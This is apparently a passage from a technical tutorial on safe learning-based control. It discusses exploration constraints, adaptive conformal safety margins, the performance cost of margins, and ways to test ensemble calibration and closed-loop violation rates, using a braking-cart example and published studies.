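Vignola and colleagues maximise reward under a minimum-information constraint,

Jₛ(π) ≥ d_σ.

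With d_σ = 1, the slightly faster laps are the best permitted policy. If the slow laps had an uncertainty of 1.5, they would already meet the constraint, and the learner would choose them for their higher reward. The learner therefore gives up reward to explore only when it would learn too little from the safe policy with the highest reward.

### When to stop exploring

The constraint also provides a stopping rule. Once no safe policy reaches the threshold, the learner drops the constraint and maximises reward alone. To make this decision safe to rely on, the theory sets the threshold at

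d_σ = εσ_w/(2GTβₙ),

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise, G the largest possible reward or cost of one step, T the number of steps, and ε the loss of reward that the engineer accepts. Two models inside the confidence band can differ in expected cost by at most 2GTβₙ/σ_w times the uncertainty visited. When every safe policy has Jₛ below d_σ, the product is less than ε. The sampled models then agree with the true system to within ε about the cost of every safe policy, and more data could not justify relaxing the constraint by much.

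This happens after a finite number of episodes if γ grows slowly enough, but the bound on that number is proportional to γ³/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound. For the cart's 20-step stop, with σ_w = 0.05, β = 7.9, G = 1 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is only 0.000008. Vignola and colleagues treat d_σ as a setting to tune and keep it fixed throughout learning.

They tested the constraint on the pendulum swing-up task against two versions of ActSafe, one with three episodes of exploration and one with five, using five training runs per method. The new method reached an optimal policy sooner than either version. In the first episode the constraint made little difference, because the policy with the highest predicted reward already visited uncertain states. When they set the threshold too high, no policy could meet it for long, and the learner soon behaved as if it had no exploration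 constraint. A very low threshold can lead to a better final policy in theory, but it slowed learning and could reduce the total reward.

This evidence comes from one small task in which swinging the pendulum is itself informative. A task where the highest-reward policy yields no information would be a harder test. The planner also enforced the threshold through a fixed penalty on any shortfall, so the penalty coefficient still had to be chosen, although the penalty disappears once the policy meets the threshold. In principle, a bad threshold can waste time but can't make the system unsafe, because the safety constraint is separate.

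### Optimism about reward and pessimism about constraints

Many learning methods explore optimistically, evaluating an untried action by the highest reward it could plausibly bring. If the actual reward is lower, the learner corrects its estimate. But optimism about constraints is dangerous, because a cart that assumes the strongest plausible brakes could brake too late and hit a wall. Safe learners therefore combine optimism about reward with pessimism about constraints, allowing an action only if it is safe under every plausible model.

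The combination can still get stuck. Suppose the fastest route to the loading bay goes down a wet ramp, which the cart may not use until it knows how well it brakes there. A few slow stops at the foot of the ramp would provide the data, but they earn little reward even on the most optimistic estimate, so a learner that always picks the permitted action with the highest optimistic reward never makes them. A minimum-information constraint can force the learner to make these stops.

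McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner too cautious to finish its task. An agent in a simulated grid can reach its goal by two paths. The short path gives more reward and usually has a lower cost, but there is a small chance that a guard appears and pushes the cost far above the limit. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit. A learner that judges policies by the average of their worst outcomes ended up taking neither path when the guard was rare enough. The researchers attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which the learner never corrected because it explored too little.

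The paper's own method, ORAC, found the long path. While exploring, it uses a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost, and it increases the weight on cost whenever the cost estimate exceeds the limit. The low estimate can make uncertain actions look safer than they are. This is acceptable in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, but on the real cart it would allow the stops that the margin is meant to prevent.

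### Safe regions the learner cannot reach

Even good exploration may miss the best safe policy. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal result only among policies connected to the initial safe ones by a continuous path of safe policies. Every policy on the path must also stay some distance ξ below the cost limit.

The level crossing from the section on sampled models shows why. The cart may stop before 9 m or beyond 11 m, but not on the crossing between them. If its first controller stops it at 8 m, small changes can move the stopping point only as far as 9 m. Stopping at 12 m might save time every day, but reaching that policy through small changes would mean using a policy that stops the cart on the crossing.

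The cart might still find the better policy if data from one side are informative enough about the other. If b is a single constant, the planner can estimate it from short stops and use it for long ones, so it can certify a stop at 12 m without trying one at 10 m. If the floor beyond the crossing is different, short stops don't help, and the engineer has to supply other evidence, such as a second safe controller that starts on the far side. More precise learning also permits a smaller ξ, and the thinner margin may connect two safe regions that looked separate.

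### When the system changes

Intersecting the ranges is valid only if the parameter never changes. Suppose the range for b is [4.8, 5.2] and the brakes then wear until b is 4.5. A reading of 4.6 is compatible with values from 4.3 to 4.9, so the new range is the overlap, [4.8, 4.9], which is smaller but doesn't contain the true b. The planner uses a b of at least 4.8, which puts the cart in danger even though every measurement was within its stated accuracy.

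If b can change by at most ρ between measurements, the controller can widen the old range by ρ before each intersection:

Θₖ₊₁ = (Θₖ ⊕ [−ρ, ρ]) ∩ Δₖ₊₁.

With ρ = 0.01 m/s² per stop, 20 stops without a measurement widen [4.8, 5.2] to [4.6, 5.4], and the speed cap falls from 9.80 to 9.59 m/s. Old data gradually lose their influence, so the cart has to keep measuring its brakes to maintain the higher cap.

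A Gaussian process needs a similar change, because its variance formula doesn't account for the age of a test. The engineer can drop tests beyond a certain age or make time one of the kernel's inputs. The standard deviation then rises again at speeds at which the cart hasn't been tested recently.

Once margins can widen, a plan that was safe at the previous step is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints. The planner can avoid sudden infeasibility by allowing for future drift, using a slightly wider parameter range at each later step of the prediction. This works for brakes that wear slowly, but covering a floor that suddenly becomes wet would require a drift bound ρ so large that past data would hardly reduce the margin.

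### Adaptive conformal updates

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no limit on how quickly the system changes. It adjusts the margin according to how often recent errors exceeded it. Let δ be the desired miss rate, and let eₜ be 1 if the overshoot at stop t exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. After each stop, the controller updates a working rate δₜ:

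δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + r(δ − eₜ).

It then sets the next margin to the (1 − δₜ₊₁) quantile of recent overshoots. With δ = 5% and a step size r of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which widens the margin. A stop without a miss raises the rate by 0.0005, so it takes 19 such stops to offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T stops,

(e₁ + … + e_T)/T = δ + (δ₁ − δ_T₊₁)/(rT).

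The working rate can't fall below −r, because the rule uses an infinite margin whenever the rate is zero or less, and no error exceeds an infinite margin. If δ₁ = 5%, the share of misses after T stops is therefore at most 5% + 0.06/(0.01T), which is 11% after 100 stops and 5.6% after 1,000. The argument doesn't require the errors to be exchangeable or even random, so the bound still holds when the floor gets wet or the controller changes its own behaviour.

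An average over many stops is a poor guide to the next one. The margin is thinnest after a long calm period, and conditions may change just then. After 400 dry stops without a miss, the working rate has risen to 25%, so the margin covers only three quarters of recent overshoots. If the floor then becomes wet and every overshoot is larger than all the earlier ones, the cart can miss 27 times in a row before the rule requires an infinite margin.

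The rule also learns only from misses. If a miss means hitting the wall, the rule can learn only when the cart crashes. An engineer can instead draw a line some distance before the wall and count each crossing as a miss, which makes misses harmless and frequent enough to be informative.

### A margin with two speeds of adaptation

*A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) combines a similar feedback rule with a learned error set. Every 50 steps, the controller simulates the ten disturbance scenarios that a Gaussian process ranks as most critical and encloses the resulting errors in a box. A separate safety margin, updated at every step, covers errors outside the box. The planner tightens its constraints by the sum of the box and the margin.

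Violations are rare and provide little feedback, so Li also counts steps on which the state enters a buffer zone just inside the limit. Treating these steps as violations would make the controller too cautious, so it adds their frequency over the last 100 steps to the target rate. On average, this correction cancels the extra events and leaves the difference between the true violation rate and δ. The buffer can therefore help the margin react sooner to a change, but it doesn't give the controller more information about the long-run violation rate.

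Li tested the method in simulation on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The model's entries were wrong by up to 5%, and the 110,000-step run had five periods, with disturbances ranging from half to 2.5 times their baseline size. The required constraint satisfaction rate was 99%, and the controller stayed close to it in every period. The regression method of Capone and colleagues was too cautious when disturbances were small, and its satisfaction rate fell to 85% when conditions changed. Li's controller also had a lower average cost than both methods it was compared with.

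Satisfying the constraints 99% of the time still permits 1,100 violations in 110,000 steps, and the requirement limits only the long-run average. A growing margin can also leave the planner without a solution, so Li softens the constraints. The proof that the violation rate converges assumes that the system settles into a stable statistical pattern, which changing disturbances prevent. The evidence for changing disturbances is therefore the simulation of one circuit. The printed update formula has the wrong sign, so a violation would reduce the margin, contrary to the text. An implementation needs the opposite sign.

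For the cart, the engineer can let such a rule increase the margin but never reduce it below the one computed from the drifting range for b. The cart is then safe whatever the rule does, as long as the limits on noise and drift are correct. If they are wrong, the margin that the rule adds after each near miss gives some protection that the range alone would not.

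## What safety margins cost in performance

A controller with a safety margin is usually slower or more wasteful than one that knows the system exactly. The cost of the margin is the performance it loses against a controller that knows the true dynamics f* and must meet the same safety requirement. Let J be the quantity to minimise, such as travel time, π the cautious controller, and π* the best safe controller for f*. The cost is

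J(π, f*) − J(π*, f*).

The informed controller also needs a margin for noise, because it doesn't know where the grit on the floor lies. The difference in performance between the two controllers therefore includes only what the cautious controller loses by not knowing the system and by using loose calculations that make its margins larger than necessary.

### Estimating the cost without the true model

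Outside a simulation, the true system f* is unknown, so the engineer can draw a model from the current belief, treat it as the real system, and run two controllers on it, one that uses the drawn model and one that uses only the data. The average difference in their performance over many draws estimates the performance loss.

Suppose the braking deceleration b has mean 5 m/s² and standard deviation 0.5, and the cart's planner uses b = 4. If the true value is 4.5, the cart passes the 10 m mark at 8.94 m/s when it could safely have been going 9.49, so the margin reduces its speed by 5.7%. If the true value is 5.5, the reduction is 14.7%. Averaged over the distribution of b, it is about 10%.

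Many optimisation programs also return a multiplier for each constraint, which shows how much the predicted cost would fall if the limit were relaxed by one unit. Near the wall, each metre of margin slows the cart by about 0.5 m/s. In the middle of a long hall the multiplier is zero, because the margin doesn't affect the plan there. Multipliers are easy to record during normal operation, but they are calculated from the learned model and are only as accurate as it is.

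### The trade-off between risk and speed

For the same belief about b, the engineer can calculate how much each standard deviation of margin reduces performance. The losses below are relative to a cart that plans for b = 5, when the true value is 5. The travel times are for a 100 m run in which the cart cruises at 10 m/s and then brakes at the assumed strength b. The whole run takes 10 + 5/b seconds.

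| Margin (standard deviations) | Assumed b (m/s²) | Loss of speed cap | Extra travel time | Chance that the brakes are weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.1% | 1.0% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 10.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 16.3% | 3.9% | 0.13% |

Each added standard deviation of margin lowers the speed cap slightly more than the one before and removes fewer percentage points of risk. Travel time changes much less than the speed cap because the cart spends most of the run far from the wall. On a 20 m run, a margin of two standard deviations would add 8.3% to the travel time.

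Widening the margin from two to three standard deviations adds 1.6 percentage points to the travel time and lowers the risk of a collision by 2.1 points. The delay affects every run, whereas a cart with weak brakes hits the wall once and is then repaired. The third standard deviation is therefore worthwhile if a collision is worse than losing about three quarters of the work the cart does before the margin next changes. That is 15 runs if test stops will narrow the range after 20, but it could be thousands if the margin is permanent.

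### Margin that the cart does not need

Some of the margin covers errors that can really happen, and some exists only because the calculation is loose. Suppose now that b is known to be 5 and the final position has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The four margins from the section on safety requirements all keep the chance of hitting the wall below 5%, at very different prices:

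| Calculation | Margin | Loss of speed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, last step only | 0.66 m | 3.4% |
| Gaussian, union bound over 20 steps | 1.12 m | 5.8% |
| Cantelli, last step only | 1.74 m | 9.1% |
| Cantelli, union bound over 20 steps | 8.0 m | 55% |

The cart needs the first 0.66 m of margin. A tighter analysis can remove the extra margin that the union bound adds, but removing the extra margin from Cantelli's inequality requires knowing more about the error distribution.

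The union bound can also be wasteful within a single step. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) notes that when a safe region has many similar flat sides, dividing the risk among them is quite conservative. Dividing a total risk of 5% equally among 20 sides requires a margin of 2.81 standard deviations at each side. If the error is equally large in both directions of the plane, a disc with a radius of 2.45 standard deviations contains it with 95% probability, however many sides the region has. The paper suggests that limiting the risk at each side separately can work better in practice. This gives a thinner margin, but the total risk in a corner may then exceed the limit for one side.

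Predicting without feedback also adds avoidable margin. The same paper simulates an underwater vehicle whose fastest unstable motion grows by 10% per step. An uncorrected error in that motion would grow 28-fold over the planner's 35 steps, so the planner includes feedback in its predictions. At the first change of direction, the planner had no data about the motion ahead and kept a margin near the end of its horizon. An ordinary linear planner, which ignored the uncertainty, broke the vehicle's pitch-angle limit at both changes of direction.

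Using one worst-case error bound everywhere also makes the safety margin larger than necessary at states with smaller errors, because the state with the largest error sets the margin for all of them. In the earlier cart example, the least-tested speed set the margin for every speed.

### A bound for the current state

Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, show how to replace such a bound. Their system follows x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where x⁺ is the next state, A and B are unknown matrices and w is Gaussian noise. Their safety filter estimates A and B by least squares and looks only one step ahead. For a limit of the form hᵀx ≤ c, the margin is

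(nβd/√s + √(2nr/δ)) · ‖h‖.

The first term accounts for the error in the estimated model. In it, n is the number of state variables, β is a confidence factor, and s measures how much information the data contain about the least-explored combination of states and actions. The number d is an upper bound on the sum of the sizes of the largest allowed state and the largest allowed action. The second term accounts for the noise, whose variance is at most r in every direction.

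The filter multiplies the errors in A and B by the state and the action, so a small state produces a small prediction error. Farokhi and colleagues therefore replace d with √(‖x‖² + U²), where x is the measured state and U is the size of the largest allowed action. If the allowed states have size up to 10 and the allowed actions up to 5, then d = 15. When the state has size 2, the replacement is 5.4 and the model term falls by 64%. At the edge of the allowed region, the replacement is 11.2, a reduction of 25%. The guarantee for the next step is unchanged, and the engineer no longer has to know in advance how large the state can become.

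The new bound still treats every action as if it pointed in the least-explored direction. An intermediate step in the proof contains a smaller quantity that depends on how well the data cover the particular state and action. Using it would shrink the margin further, but the margin would then depend on the action, which would make the filter's optimisation problem slightly harder.

The noise term leaves more room for improvement. With two state variables and δ = 5%, it is 8.9√r. Half of δ is available for noise, so the term only needs to cover the noise with probability 97.5%. The paper assumes Gaussian noise, for which a disc of radius 2.7√r is enough, and an engineer could therefore cut the term by about 70%.

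More data shrink the model term towards zero if the system keeps moving in all directions, but they don't affect the noise term while r is fixed. The paper's second filter therefore estimates the noise covariance too. It uses the early measurements to fit the model and the later ones to estimate the noise, so improving the model worsens the noise estimate. It also divides δ among three possible failures instead of two, which multiplies the noise term by 1.22. Even with unlimited data, estimating the noise reduces the noise term only if r is more than 1.5 times the true variance. If r is four times the true variance, the noise term eventually falls by 39%.

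Farokhi and colleagues give no simulations, so the practical gain is unknown. They also leave recursive feasibility to future work.

### Lap times of miniature race cars

Racing is a good test of how much safety margins reduce performance, because the fastest line runs close to the edge of the track. Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, simulated a car whose parameters differed from the nominal model's by up to 15%. They included a reference controller that knew the true parameters, so the study measures the performance loss directly. The learning controllers used 350 data points from a single lap and planned 30 steps ahead, each 30 ms long.

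Averaged over 200 runs with random disturbances, the reference controller took 8.76 s per lap. A controller with a full Gaussian process took 8.80 s (0.5% slower), and one with a faster approximation took 8.90 s (1.6% slower). The nominal controller had no margin for model error but took 9.55 s, excluding eight runs in which it lost the track completely. The wrong model therefore added far more lap time than the margin did, and learning improved both speed and safety.

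A strict guarantee could reduce performance by more than these small losses. The planner's margin was a disc with a radius of one standard deviation in the most uncertain direction, which contains only 39% of predicted positions. The researchers also applied the margin only to the first 15 steps of the plan and let the solver exceed it at a penalty. The reference controller was also less safe than the full Gaussian process. Its average squared violation was about four times as large, partly because it ignored an error from dividing time into steps, which the Gaussian process had partly learned. At equal safety, the reference controller would probably have been slower.

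The full Gaussian process also took about 100 ms to compute each plan, but the car needed one every 30 ms, so only the approximate version could have driven a real car. In the thesis *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*, Hewing (2020) reports significant performance improvements in later experiments with real race cars.

*L4acados* (2024), a paper on software for fast planning with learned models, shows how the performance lost to safety margins shrinks as data accumulate. In its 100-second driving simulation, the nominal model assumed the car had rear-wheel drive instead of four-wheel drive and overestimated its grip.

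| Controller | Laps | Loss against exact model | Left the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20.3 | 0 | No |
| Nominal model | 20.4 | None | Yes |
| Gaussian process, no data | 15.7 | 23% | No |
| Gaussian process, learning as it drives | 17.2 | 15% | No |
| Gaussian process, 400 data points | 19.4 | 4% | No |

Using the 400 data points regained 3.7 of the 4.6 laps initially lost to the margin. The car that learned as it drove did worse because it stored at most 100 points and its total includes the cautious early laps. All the controllers, including the one with the exact model, kept a further fixed distance from the edge to allow for delays and unfinished optimisation, so the table does not show how that distance affected performance.

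Part of the remaining loss comes from the solver. When the researchers let it run until the plan stopped improving, the car with 400 points completed 20.1 laps, a gain of 0.7. But each plan then took 239 ms on average instead of 12 ms, so they had to slow the simulation down. The planner also doesn't account for how its own actions affect the uncertainty, so it can't choose a speed with less uncertainty to get a thinner margin, although that might sometimes make the car faster.

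The researchers then repeated the experiment with a real 1:24 scale car. Without data, the car stayed near the centre of the track. With 400 points recorded on that first drive, it took corners more sharply and faster. They give no lap counts for the real car, and no exact model of it exists for comparison.

They also tested a full-size vehicle in a double lane change at 30 km/h. With 136 data points and a required probability of 95%, the learned controller followed the path more accurately and with gentler steering than the nominal one. It needed 8.2 ms per plan, well within the 20 ms available. The learned controller used both a corrected model and a safety margin, so the improvement doesn't show how much the margin alone reduced performance.

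### Learning the margin from violations

An engineer can also tune the margin so that the system violates its constraint exactly as often as the requirement allows. Capone and colleagues model the probability of meeting the constraint as a function of the margin, using a Gaussian process whose output is mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The controller runs with one margin until its behaviour settles, then records at each step whether it met the constraint. The algorithm updates the Gaussian process with these records and moves to the smallest margin predicted to be sufficient. It occasionally tries a random margin to avoid missing part of the range.

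The range may include negative margins, which allow the plan to overstep the limit. This can be acceptable because the controller replans at every step and may never carry out the part of the plan that breaks the limit. The measured violation rate reflects the effect of replanning, which is usually left out when a margin is derived from predictions.

In their DC-DC converter simulation, Capone and colleagues compared this method with three others that required a known noise distribution. One derived the margin from an interval containing most of the noise, another computed probabilistic reachable sets, and the third used random samples with an extra constraint on the first step. The learned margins matched the required constraint satisfaction rate to within one percentage point and gave the lowest average cost.

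The learned margin's advantage was especially large when the noise was uniform, because the interval and reachable-set methods then relied on Chebyshev's inequality, a distribution-free bound like Cantelli's. With Gaussian noise, the interval method performed about as well as the learned margin. Much of the saving therefore came from avoiding a loose bound, and an engineer who knows the noise distribution could get a similar saving by calculation. The researchers ran only one simulation per setting, so small differences in cost mean little.

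Learning the margin takes a lot of data. The comparison used 150 updates, each with 500 steps of waiting and 5,000 of recording, or 825,000 steps in total. A converter may complete that many quickly, but a cart that makes 50 runs a day would need 100 working days to record 5,000 runs with a single margin. Even if none of those runs ended in a collision, the true failure rate could still be 0.06%, which is 75 times the factory's limit of 0.0008%.

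Like the adaptive conformal rule, the algorithm learns from violations, and its initial margin was too small in the experiment. Capone and colleagues suggest starting with a range of cautious margins and gradually widening the range. Even so, learned tightening suits only systems where violations are frequent and harmless.

### Where to spend the effort

A tuning procedure should keep the choice of risk separate from the search for performance.

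1. Fix the risk limit before measuring performance. An engineer who has already seen how much faster the cart goes at 5% risk may find reasons to accept 5%.
2. Simulate the controller on many plausible models, with the margin at zero, half, one and one and a half times its calculated value. Plot performance and the violation rate against the margin.
3. Find the smallest margin that meets the risk limit. The performance gained between the calculated margin and this one is the price of avoidable conservatism, as far as the simulated models resemble the real system.
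4. Replace one loose calculation at a time, simulate again, and work first on the change that gains most.

The sources of conservatism interact, so the apparent benefit of each replacement depends on the order in which they are made. Replacing only Cantelli's inequality cuts the cart's margin from 8 m to 1.12 m, and replacing only the union bound cuts it to 1.74 m. Whichever replacement comes first therefore appears to remove nearly all of the excess margin, leaving little for the second to remove.

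More data may recover more performance than a tighter bound. Replacing the union bound in the Gaussian calculation recovers 2.4 percentage points of the cart's speed cap. One test stop with a measurement error of 0.25 m/s² reduces the standard deviation of b from 0.5 to 0.22. If the measurement is close to 5, the loss from a two-standard-deviation margin falls from 10.6% to 4.6%. The engineer should therefore make the test stop first. Once many tests have measured b precisely, another stop gains almost nothing, and replacing the union bound gains more.

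The simulated curve can show that a margin is wasteful, but it isn't enough to justify a thinner margin on the real system. If all the simulated carts have b above 4, planning for b = 3.5 will look like pure waste on the curve, whatever the real brakes are like.

### When a larger margin is more dangerous

A margin that protects against one hazard can increase the risk from another. Suppose the level crossing still lies between 9 and 11 m, the wall is now at 13 m, and the cart has to stop in the 2 m between them. A planner that considers only the wall and keeps a margin of 2.5 m will stop the cart at 10.5 m, on the crossing. Driving more slowly may not help either, because the cart spends four times as long on the crossing at 2 m/s as at 8 m/s.

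The remedy is to include the crossing as a constraint and tighten both ends of the stopping space. If the position error can be up to e in either direction, the cart must aim for a point between 11 + e and 13 − e. When e is more than 1 m, no such point exists, and the cart should wait in front of the crossing until better data reduce the error.

Operators can also make a large margin unsafe by switching it off. Suppose they accept a margin of two standard deviations but find driving with three so slow that they disable the safeguard in one run out of 20, and then drive as if b were 5. The chance that the brakes are weaker than assumed is 0.13% in the other 19 runs and 50% in that one, so the average is 2.6%. With the two-deviation margin, which they never disable, the chance is 2.3%. In this example, the larger margin is worse if operators disable it in more than about 4% of runs. The engineer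 should therefore log every run in which someone switches the safeguard off, and include those runs when comparing margins.

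## Testing the controller and recognising its failures

The tests begin with single predictions and end with the complete controller, because a collision alone doesn't show which part was wrong. An engineer checks the coverage of one-step errors and then of whole rollouts, and then checks coverage again on the states the controller visits. Finally, the engineer runs the controller in closed loop, where it chooses the actions, and measures how often it violates constraints and how often it uses the fallback.

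### One-step errors

The engineer takes recorded steps not used in training, predicts each next state, and counts how many errors lie within the stated range. If the errors are normally distributed and the model's standard deviation σ is right, about 68% lie within one σ and 95% within two.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, ran this check on a published model of a four-legged robot. The model is an ensemble of five networks, and their disagreement serves as σ. Only 16% of the one-step errors lay within one σ, and σ would have to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68%. Disagreement did rank the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. An engineer can therefore use it to tell which predictions are riskier, but can't use it as a distance from the wall without rescaling it. The evidence comes from one robot, one gait and 20 non-overlapping stretches of data, and Singh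 didn't train a controller, so the study doesn't show how the wrongly scaled σ would affect control.

The networks' own noise estimates were even worse, about 1,800 times smaller than the error. Singh traces this to the training code, which draws a sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the measurement y. The expected penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the data are. The symptom is a noise estimate that keeps shrinking as training continues, and the remedy is to train on the likelihood, which also penalises a σ that is too small. On synthetic data with known noise, the faulty loss gave estimates 22 times too small, while the likelihood gave estimates within 2% of the truth on average. The robot's code doesn't use these noise estimates for control, but a safety filter that built its tube from them would have almost no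 margin.

### Whole rollouts

If the margin is meant to protect a whole run, the engineer should count the share of held-out runs that stay inside the predicted tube at every step. Twenty runs of 100 steps count as 20 trials rather than 2,000, because errors within a run are correlated.

In Singh's test, one-σ coverage fell to 4.6% over 100 steps. The published code gives every network the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so differences between the networks never build up. When each network received its own prediction instead, coverage rose to 33%. Rescaling σ separately for each horizon brought one-σ coverage close to 68%, but two-σ coverage over 100 steps was only 84%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Safety margins depend on those large errors, so engineers should measure coverage at the level the margin uses.

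The test data must also be new to the model. For the models Singh trained, the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps was 35% lower on training episodes than on held-out ones, which made the ensemble look better calibrated than it was.

### The states that the controller visits

Good average coverage can hide bad coverage near the limit, where it matters most. Suppose 90% of the cart's recorded stops began at low speed, and the margin covered 99% of them. The other 10% began near the speed cap, and the margin covered 59%. Average coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, exactly as required. If a new controller made half its stops near the cap, the margin would cover only 79% of its stops.

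Fast plans lie close to the limit, so an optimising controller tends to operate there. The engineer should run the new controller with a wide margin, record its errors, and calculate coverage separately for each range of speed and distance from the limit. In Singh's data, rescaled predictions on unseen episodes had an almost ideal pooled one-σ coverage of 67% over 100 steps. Yet only 72 of 180 checks, each on one part of the data at one horizon, came close enough to the target.

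*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the states into regions and gives each its own conformal bound. It also raises the quantile in each region, because the error distribution may change under a different controller. If the change can move at most 3% of the probability, a 98% quantile preserves 95% coverage. This requires at least 49 held-out runs per region instead of 19, and the engineer still has to justify the 3%.

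### Violations in closed loop

Suppose the complete controller makes n independent test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
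|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 374,000 | 0.0008% |

The last row is the factory's limit. One cart would need 30 years of normal work to complete that test, so test runs alone can't establish a rate that low. The engineer also needs a physical bound on the error, or a backup whose safety doesn't depend on the learned model.

With one violation in 300 runs, the bound rises to 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes about 473 runs in total. If the engineer changes the controller after the violation, the count must restart from zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which the building study used, gives a much weaker bound of 7.1% for 300 runs without a violation, because it doesn't make use of the absence of violations.

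The number of independent trials may be smaller than the number of runs. If 20 carts make 15 runs each and brake strength varies mainly between carts, the 300 runs provide little information about carts outside the sample. If none of the 20 carts violates the limit, this shows only that at most 13.9% of all carts would violate it in such a test. The bound for a particular condition also depends on the number of runs made under that condition. If 15 of the 300 runs took place on a wet floor, the bound for wet floors alone is 18%.

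### How often the fallback acts

A cart could complete 300 safe runs because its emergency brake stopped it in 60 of them. The record would be good evidence that the brake works, but weaker evidence that the planner does. The engineer should therefore report the violation rate together with the share of steps on which the planner found no safe plan, and the largest number of such steps in a row.

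The number of consecutive steps on which the filter finds no plan shows whether the backup plan ran out. In the drone benchmark for UPSi, Frauenknecht and colleagues used nine-step plans, which leave eight backup actions after the controller applies the first. The filter found no plan on 430 training steps, but this total doesn't show whether more than eight of them ever occurred in a row.

### Models that share an error

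Suppose the engineer trains all five of the cart's brake models on dry road. The weakest has b = 4.4 m/s², so the planner allows 9.38 m/s at 10 m from the wall. On a wet road the brakes achieve only b = 3 m/s², so the cart needs 14.7 m to stop and hits the wall at 5.3 m/s.

The models' standard deviation is still 0.49, because none of them has any information about wet roads. Their mean of 5.0 is wrong by about four standard deviations. The sign of a shared error is that all the models are wrong in the same direction by much more than they disagree with each other. The controller can measure this during the stop, but by then the cart is too close to the wall.

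More networks trained on the same data would probably share the error. The remedy is to hold some conditions out of training and test the ensemble on them, starting with a slow stop on a wet road far from the wall. Until that test is done, the planner should use a physical lower limit for b or keep off wet roads.

Networks can also share errors because they share parts. In Singh's published ensemble, the networks had 89% of their parameters in common. Training the networks separately raised one-σ coverage over 100 steps from 42% to 48% on held-out episodes. This was still well below the nominal 68%, even though the test used the same robot and gait as the training data.

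In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied how latent models behave when started from unfamiliar states. These models compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. On each of four simulated tasks, they trained five models for a million steps and started 50-step rollouts from the states where an ensemble of five predictors disagreed most. An ensemble that directly predicted physical states became unstable, and its disagreement grew with its error. The latent models instead drifted back to familiar situations, where disagreement fell even though the predictions no longer matched the real system.

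Berger and colleagues' analysis of this drift shows that low disagreement late in a rollout can be misleading. They call the analysis qualitative, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The familiar situations were sometimes also highly rewarded, which made the models overestimate the return. The engineer should compare the prediction with the measured trajectory and use the highest disagreement along the rollout, not just the last value, as the warning.

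### A planner that finds the model's errors

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model can be "wrong in the direction the policy wants". The size of the effect depends on how many plans the planner compares.

Suppose 100 plans would all stop the cart at the same point, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The planner picks the plan that is predicted to stop farthest from the wall. That prediction is on average 1 m too optimistic. A margin of 0.66 m would cover 95% of plans chosen in advance, but it covers the plan the planner picks only 0.6% of the time. Similar plans usually have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but the chosen plan's prediction still tends to be too optimistic.

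The engineer can compare the model's prediction errors on plans the planner chose with those on safe plans picked at random. If only the chosen plans turn out worse than predicted, the planner is exploiting the model. An error bound that holds at every input prevents this, as long as its assumptions are true. With an ensemble, the engineer can keep plans out of regions where its members disagree strongly, as UPSi's certainty constraint does.

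*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts a simulated rollout short when the predictions of any two networks differ by more than a threshold. The method is meant to make an existing policy more robust, but without this cut-off it performed worse than the original policy. Limiting disagreement doesn't remove errors that all the networks share, so the engineer also needs real measurements from the plans the planner ranks highest.

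### New policies and old calibration data

A policy can change how the people and machines around it behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car near a pedestrian who moves away from it, while the car's predictor assumes that the pedestrian walks at a constant velocity. The tube around the predicted path was supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs.

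Two methods that never updated their calibration had coverage close to zero. Another method recalibrated after every policy change, but its tube was always calibrated for the previous policy. Its coverage also dropped to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the policy stopped changing much.

The remedy in the paper is to recalibrate and then add a margin for the next change. Let q be the conformal radius measured under the present policy. If changing the car's action by one unit moves the pedestrian by at most β, the next radius must be at least

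q + β × (largest change in the car's actions).

The new actions depend on the new radius, so the planner can't calculate one before the other. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore assume that a change in the radius of one metre moves the pedestrian, through the change in policy, by at most κ metres, with κ below 1. When q is smaller than the present radius r, the smallest safe new radius is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

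In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others with r = 8 m, q = 1.31 m and κ = 0.6. The formula reduced the radius from 8 m to 3.82 m rather than directly to 1.31 m, and after five updates the radius was about 1 m. In both simulations, coverage with this method stayed at or above the 90% target.

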